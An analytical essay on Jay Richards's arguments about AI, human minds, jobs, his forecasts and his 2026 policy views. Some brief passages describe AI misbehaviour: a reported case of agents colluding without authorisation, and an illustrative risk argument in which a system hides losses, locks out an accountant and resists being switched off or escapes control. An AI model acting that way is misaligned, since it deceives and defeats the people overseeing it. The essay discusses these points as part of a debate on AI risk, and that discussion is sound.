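Richards also relies on theology to account for the spiritual part of human nature. In the podcast that Mind Matters excerpted, he said people are "made from the dust of the earth and the breath of God". He thinks that bearing the image of a creator explains human invention much better than Kurzweil's story of cosmic evolution does. But a materialist would also expect people to be inventive, since inventiveness helped their ancestors survive, so human inventiveness doesn't favour either view by much.

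Turing considered a version of the theological argument in 1950. In this version, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted none of this, but he tried to answer in theological terms. He argued that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. Engineers who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do by having children. Both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing called this mere speculation and said that theological arguments did not impress him much.

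*God, souls, and Turing*, a later paper, argues that the theological objection is much stronger than Turing supposed. Richards could also accept Turing's point that God might be able to give a machine a soul. But engineers can't make God do it by building a faster computer, and Richards could say there is no sign that it has happened. The doctrine then wouldn't rule out a machine with a mind, and Richards would be roughly where he was in 2002, willing to be persuaded by good evidence.

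Not all Christians believe in an immaterial soul. Dembski discusses Nancey Murphy, a theologian at Fuller Seminary, who holds that people are purely physical beings whom God made and will resurrect. She argues that the division into body and soul came from the Greeks, not the Old Testament. The Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen also thinks that people are material things. Dembski objects that Murphy's view turns people into machines, but he defines a machine as any system that its physical parts and their motions fully characterise, which he says includes living organisms. A person could be a machine in that sense and still have very little in common with a computer.

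Richards also draws moral conclusions from the doctrine. In *Don't Fear the Robots. Fear the Robot Philosophers* (2018), he answers a philosopher who took conscious robots seriously but denied that anyone has rights. Richards replies that all people have the same rights, whatever their government says, because God made them in his image. In his 2026 article, he adds that their dignity doesn't depend on how well they perform compared with a language model.

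One can agree about dignity without accepting the theology. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, Harcourt notes that people already give each other names rather than numbers, and treat a dead body with solemnity although its intelligence has gone, while a robot that has stopped working is rubbish. If dignity doesn't depend on output, people would keep it even if machines did everything better, but it also doesn't guarantee anyone a job.

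### From minds to jobs

In the 2019 podcast, Richards said that people needn't worry about machines replacing them "because they're not what we are". But one of his favourite comparisons suggests that a machine can replace something without becoming it. Richards wrote in 2018 that there is no more reason to think that computers will become conscious than to think that strong tractors will become oxen. Tractors still replaced oxen on American farms, because farmers wanted their fields ploughed and didn't mind whether an animal or a machine did it.

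The Chinese Room raises the same problem for him. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. A bank could therefore replace its Chinese-speaking clerks with the room to answer letters, and its customers wouldn't notice. If Searle is right, something that understands nothing can do a job that seems to require understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's argument isn't aimed at weak AI, which may be all that an employer wants. An essay in Aeon warns that debates about human-like machines often conflate intelligence, consciousness and personhood. A machine might need only intelligence to take someone's job.

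So Richards must also assume that there will be enough paid work that only a free and conscious agent can do. He came close to saying this when he told Human Progress that machines would have to be "relevantly like us" to replace us, but which human traits matter for a job depends on what the customer is paying for.

His best support for the premise is his claim that meaningful information comes only from agents, who act for purposes and try to meet other people's needs. Engineers can measure the information in a message without asking whether it means anything, but customers want information that is meaningful. Richards says that producing it takes creative freedom, the kind a pianist gains when she gives up years of evenings to practise and can then play what she couldn't before. In his Dallas talk, reported by Mind Matters, he called creative freedom the chief virtue and said that anything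 able to develop virtue must have agency and first-person experience. He expects an information economy to suit people better than farming did, because animals could do much of the farm work but can't produce meaningful information.

But "meaningful" can describe either how someone made a thing or what other people can do with it. If a text is meaningful only when somebody meant something by it, then only agents can write one, almost by definition. But a company that needs a contract translated can use an accurate translation whether or not the translator meant anything by it. Richards told Human Progress that algorithms were already writing stock market news, and explained that such writing is formulaic. Language models now write poems, college-level essays and computer programs. In 2002, Dembski wrote in *The Primacy of the First Person* that he had not found software that could understand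 language above the level of a three-year-old. Language models can now hold conversations that no three-year-old could, whatever they do or don't understand.

Richards also said in the interview that AI systems do nothing beyond what their designers intended. Turing had answered a similar objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. He replied that machines often surprised him, and asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. A surprising result doesn't prove that a machine has a mind, but a firm that wants a new slogan can use one written by a machine whether or not the machine has a mind.

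The premise is more plausible for work that involves deciding what is worth making. In his 2019 lecture, Richards described machines as prostheses that people use to create value, and a prosthesis is useless without someone who wants to do something with it. But one person may be able to direct many machines, so there could be few such jobs.

It is most plausible where the customer is paying for the one who does the work. A woman who hires a companion for her elderly father may want him to spend his afternoons with someone who cares about him. A machine that only imitated caring wouldn't give her that, however good the imitation, so whether Richards is right about minds matters a great deal here.

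## His forecasts about AI and his 2026 views on risk and regulation

Richards described what he expected of AI in an interview with Human Progress, just as language models were becoming famous. Human Progress published the interview on May 3, 2024, but he says in it that "here we are in 2022", and the host asks about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022. If Richards had the year right, they recorded it that December.

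Six of his claims are specific enough to check four years later.

| What Richards said | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is "almost all marketing hype" | Wrong about what AI can do |
| AI systems do nothing beyond what their designers intended | Wrong |
| A fully automated truck is much harder to build than a 90 percent automated one | Right so far |
| Some physical work is harder to automate than mental work | Right so far, but robots are improving |
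| Interpersonal skills will become more valuable | Too early to tell |
| Coders are easier to replace than people with those skills | Right that AI can do much of the coding; too early to tell about the comparison |

### Trucks and robots

Richards told Human Progress that automated trucks might fill the highways within ten years, a possibility he granted so as not to make his own case too easy. But he expected the last tenth of the engineering to be much harder than the rest. This matters for jobs because a truck that can handle everything except construction zones still needs a driver in the cab.

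Driverless cars have run into this problem. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from freeways on November 11, after three drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. Remote staff also help its cars when they run into problems.

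Richards was right about the difficulty, but Waymo didn't have to solve it before selling rides. It keeps its cars on streets they can handle with nobody in the driver's seat.

Trucks are further behind. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed start-ups but now sees "signs of life". The autonomous vehicles of Aurora, the company he discusses most, had driven 440,000 miles by June, roughly what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year. A freight carrier has agreed to buy 500 vehicles with Aurora's system. According to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026), the manufacturer Roush wants to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. California has only just begun to allow tests. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving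 trucks are already testing*, reports that the state issued its first permits days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Richards's ten years run until 2032, so the truckers he worries about may keep their jobs for some time, though perhaps not for a whole career.

He also relied on Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play board games like an adult than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people do both without noticing how, so they underestimate the difficulty and can't write down the rules for a machine. Richards's example was picking up a glass, which involves judging its weight in advance and adjusting one's grip by sight and touch. He said there was still no robot housekeeper,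 even though IBM's chess computer had beaten the world champion in the 1990s.

Robots have improved since then. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, though one failure in 25 is still a lot in that setting. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

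Moravec's paradox is awkward for Richards, though, because he also told Human Progress that the information economy suits human beings better than farming did. If Moravec was right, machines should advance fastest in information work, as they have since 2022, and take over a good deal of office work before they can replace a plumber.

### Programming, proofs and people skills

In programming, for example, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, moved a program of about 535,000 lines into a different programming language in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild another large program in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most to lead the project estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

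Richards deserves credit for doubting that everyone would need to become a coder. In February 2026, a columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer described a sharp drop in entry-level hiring of programmers, and the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also suggest a decline.

These results are hard to reconcile with his remark about hype. In the abridged transcript, Human Progress' *Human Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the remark is narrower and applies only to the term "artificial intelligence". That is a complaint about a name, which good software could not refute. But Richards was reassuring people who feared for their jobs, and they needed to know what the technology would be able to do.

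Mathematics is an even harder case for him. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer checked every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026): "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

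Richards could say that Claude did what its designers intended, since they wanted it to be good at mathematics. His claim would then be true but not very reassuring, because a machine that finds proofs its designers couldn't find can also do work they never planned for. Some AI behaviour doesn't fit even this generous reading. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that AI agents in an OpenAI test had acted together in ways nobody had authorised.

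None of this shows that the agents had wills of their own. Richards treated "it has no will" and "it does only what its designers intended" as nearly the same point, but ordinary software has no will and still does things its programmers never intended when it has bugs.

His forecast about interpersonal skills continues an older trend. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), by the economist David Deming, found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labour force between 1980 and 2012, before machines could hold a conversation. Customer service is also interpersonal work, and it is among the occupations where young people's employment has fallen most. Managers, whom Richards mainly had in mind, may be safer, but a firm that needs one programmer instead of ten also needs less management.

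### The Heritage paper of June 2026

By 2026 Richards was writing about the technology with more respect. In his May article on UBI, he said that skilled users can get language models to draft legal briefs, debug code and diagnose medical images. He also cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that 10 to 15 percent of American jobs could vanish within five years.

Richards went further in a June paper with Bret Swanson, who directs Heritage's Center for Technology and the Human Person. They wrote it to describe the policy landscape before anyone rushed to legislate. They expect AI to be "more transformational" than computers, the internet, mobile technology and earlier breakthroughs in machine learning combined. They compare the $2.2 trillion that the United States invested in internet networks over thirty years with an estimated $7.6 trillion for AI over the next five. That spending reflects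 investors' high expectations for AI, but investors have been wrong before.

The paper sorts opinion about AI along three main axes, few of which match the usual division between left and right. On the pace and nature of change, "deflationists" think recent advances are modest and may soon stall, while "inflationists" think they are revolutionary. On whether the technology is good, views range from those of transhumanists, who hope to escape the limits of the human body, to those of neo-Luddites, who think new technology is almost entirely harmful. On safety, the paper contrasts effective altruists, whom it describes as mostly secular "doomers", with accelerationists, who think the benefits far outweigh the risks.

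Swanson and Richards recommend "prudent inflationism", or taking the transformation seriously without hype. They reject both extremes on the other two axes, and they want American safeguards rather than global controls.

Their first axis combines expectations of AI with views about its nature, which Richards usually treats separately. They say deflationists expect less from AI and are also warier of describing it as conscious or as an agent. Richards now expects a great deal from AI but is as wary as ever of calling it an agent, so he is an inflationist about its effects and a deflationist about its nature. These views are consistent, but "prudent inflationism" describes only the first.

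So the main change in his views since the interview is in how much he thinks AI can do. The paper still says that people would be less anxious if the technology were called "stochastic statistical modeling", much as he had proposed "statistical algorithms" in 2022. He still rejects the idea that AI will cause lasting unemployment. He expects severe disruption, as he did in 2018, when he wrote that half of existing jobs might disappear.

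Swanson and Richards predict that AI will disrupt jobs, and they say that some jobs should disappear. Their example is health care, which they call bloated and a burden on families and businesses. AI could make it cheaper, but only by disrupting the work of millions of people, and they doubt that politically powerful industries will allow that disruption. If they are right, AI may spread slowly where people would benefit most from lower prices.

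They worry most about children. They write that AI could become the best educational tool ever made, or could destroy education by doing pupils' reading, writing and thinking for them. A child who never learns to analyse a text or multiply won't be able to use the tools well. They want more parental control and age-appropriate limits for children, but don't say who should set or enforce the limits.

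### The pope's encyclical

According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope signed his letter on AI on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on capital and labour. The Vatican released the new letter on May 25, and Richards, writing as a Catholic and a policy analyst, welcomed it in an article the same day.

Richards agreed with most of Pope Leo's text. The pope writes that nobody has to earn human dignity, and he warns against defining people by "what they achieve or produce". Richards's favourite part was the criticism of transhumanism, in which Leo calls human limitations "not defects to be eliminated" but part of what makes people open to God and one another. This fits Richards's long disagreement with Kurzweil, but it leaves open which limits people should accept. Glasses, for example, overcome a limitation,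 and nobody objects to them. Swanson and Richards also hope biotechnology will give millions of people longer and healthier lives, though they fear a "eugenic arms race" for perfect babies. They judge a technology by whether it serves human dignity, which seems right but won't decide many of the hard cases.

Richards was less happy with the policies the encyclical might encourage. He noted that the pope discusses mass unemployment at length, and he called the prediction of it "at best, a conjecture" that politicians and others could use to justify harmful rules. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, makes a similar complaint for the libertarian Cato Institute, though he grants that AI is already suppressing entry-level hiring in some industries.

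"Conjecture" is a fair description, but it also applies to Richards's own forecast that there will be enough new jobs. As Tawil argues, governments can start preparing before anyone knows which forecast is right.

The pope's warning about defining people by what they produce also doesn't depend on a forecast of mass unemployment. A company that uses software to time its warehouse workers' every movement could treat them as less than human without laying any of them off.

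Older Catholic teaching on work is more critical of machines than Swanson and Richards suggest. They introduce their list of policy questions with a passage from *Laborem Exercens* (1981) in which John Paul II calls technology "undoubtedly man's ally". They leave out the next sentence, where he adds that it can become "almost his enemy", for example when it supplants workers or puts many of them out of work. Richards would agree about the lost jobs, but he trusts markets much more to replace them.

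### Catastrophe without consciousness

In the 2022 interview, Richards complained that people were panicking about "Skynet and the robots waking up". Skynet is the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In the 2026 paper, the list of things effective altruists fear starts with "sentient killer robots", the only item that requires a conscious AI, and continues with the Singularity, AIs that create more AIs and a dangerous superintelligence.

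The main arguments for worrying about AI don't require it to be conscious. Developers train a system instead of writing out everything it will do, so it may end up pursuing something other than what they wanted. Whatever it pursues, it will usually do better if nobody switches it off and it controls more money and computers. If it is also much better than people at planning, persuasion and programming, they may not be able to stop it. For example, a system trained to raise a company's share price might learn, without feeling anything, to hide losses and then to lock out the accountant who could report them.

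Even critics describe the argument this way. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, summarizes it as the claim that a superintelligence destroys people because it is misaligned, meaning it has the wrong goals, and because they are too outclassed to resist. Some conservatives also define the danger by what AI can do. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* concerns a system that could match people at every task and then improve itself. Richards's Heritage colleague Upadhyaya (2026) argues in *AI: Why We Can’t Stop (but Must Steer)* that systems past certain capability thresholds begin to resemble nuclear technology.

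Weak AI, in Richards's own terms, could therefore cause a catastrophe. A guided missile follows its target without wanting anything and is no less dangerous for that, so the risk would remain even if, as Richards might answer, only an agent can pursue a goal.

Richards said in 2022 that AI systems do nothing beyond what their designers intended, but this is one of his forecasts that failed. If it were true, it would be a good answer to the argument above, because such a system could be misused but could never pursue a goal its designers hadn't given it.

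A better objection is that nobody knows whether an AI could improve itself too fast for people to react, or whether its mistakes about goals would threaten everyone. Just Tech, a site of the Social Science Research Council, mocks the superintelligence in these stories as a "quasi-magical entity". A deflationist can add that progress may stop well short of it. Swanson and Richards expect an enormous transformation, so they can't easily say that progress will stall, but they can still doubt that it will lead to a superintelligence.

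Swanson prefers the accelerationists' answer, that good AI can counter bad AI. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026), which he wrote without Richards, he points out that the company Hugging Face used a freely available Chinese model to repel an attack by an OpenAI model. This is evidence that defenders can use AI too, but it is less helpful if the attacking system is far more capable than anything the defenders have, or if their own AI has the wrong goals.

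### Capture, China and the limits of legislators

Richards's case against heavy regulation is stronger than his treatment of catastrophe. His main worry is regulatory capture, in which powerful companies help write rules that keep out their competitors. If a safety rule cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million couldn't pay. The big company might welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer.

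His example is a conference that the Pontifical Academy for Life held in February 2020. Executives from IBM and Microsoft joined political and UN officials in signing a statement that called for "new forms of regulation". Their signatures are a reason for suspicion but not proof, because a company that thought AI was dangerous might also sign it. Legislators can also reduce the problem by applying the most expensive rules only to the largest developers.

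Richards also argues against global regulation of AI by appealing to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher authority shouldn't take over what a lower one can do for itself. Within the United States, the same principle seems to favour regulation by the states, yet he and Swanson warn that a patchwork of state laws would ruin America's competitive edge. They could reply that it makes no sense for fifty states to write separate rules for a product that people use everywhere. But that reply would also support some international rules, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control wouldn't stop at national borders.

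Some at the Heritage Foundation are more reluctant to give up state laws. The foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that Congress should pass federal standards before it considers overriding the states, because people won't use AI they don't trust.

Swanson and Richards oppose a pause mainly because of China. They describe it as a rival or close second to the United States in AI and robots, and a pause that bound only American companies would help it catch up. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that both countries could verify, like the Cold War arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Verifying an AI agreement would be harder, though, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can find out what a data centre is training. And if the danger is that nobody can control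 the most advanced systems, building them first wouldn't protect the United States.

Swanson and Richards also say that safety worries "nearly ground AI to a halt" under President Biden. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that the administration was close to allowing only two or three approved AI providers. But the current boom began during Biden's presidency, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out.

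They are more convincing when they say that AI changes faster than legislatures can act. The European Commission's 2021 draft of its AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them later. A detailed law about today's systems could easily be out of date before it took effect. That is a good reason to avoid such laws, but not a reason to oppose requiring developers to test their most capable models and report the results, which would give legislators information they lack.
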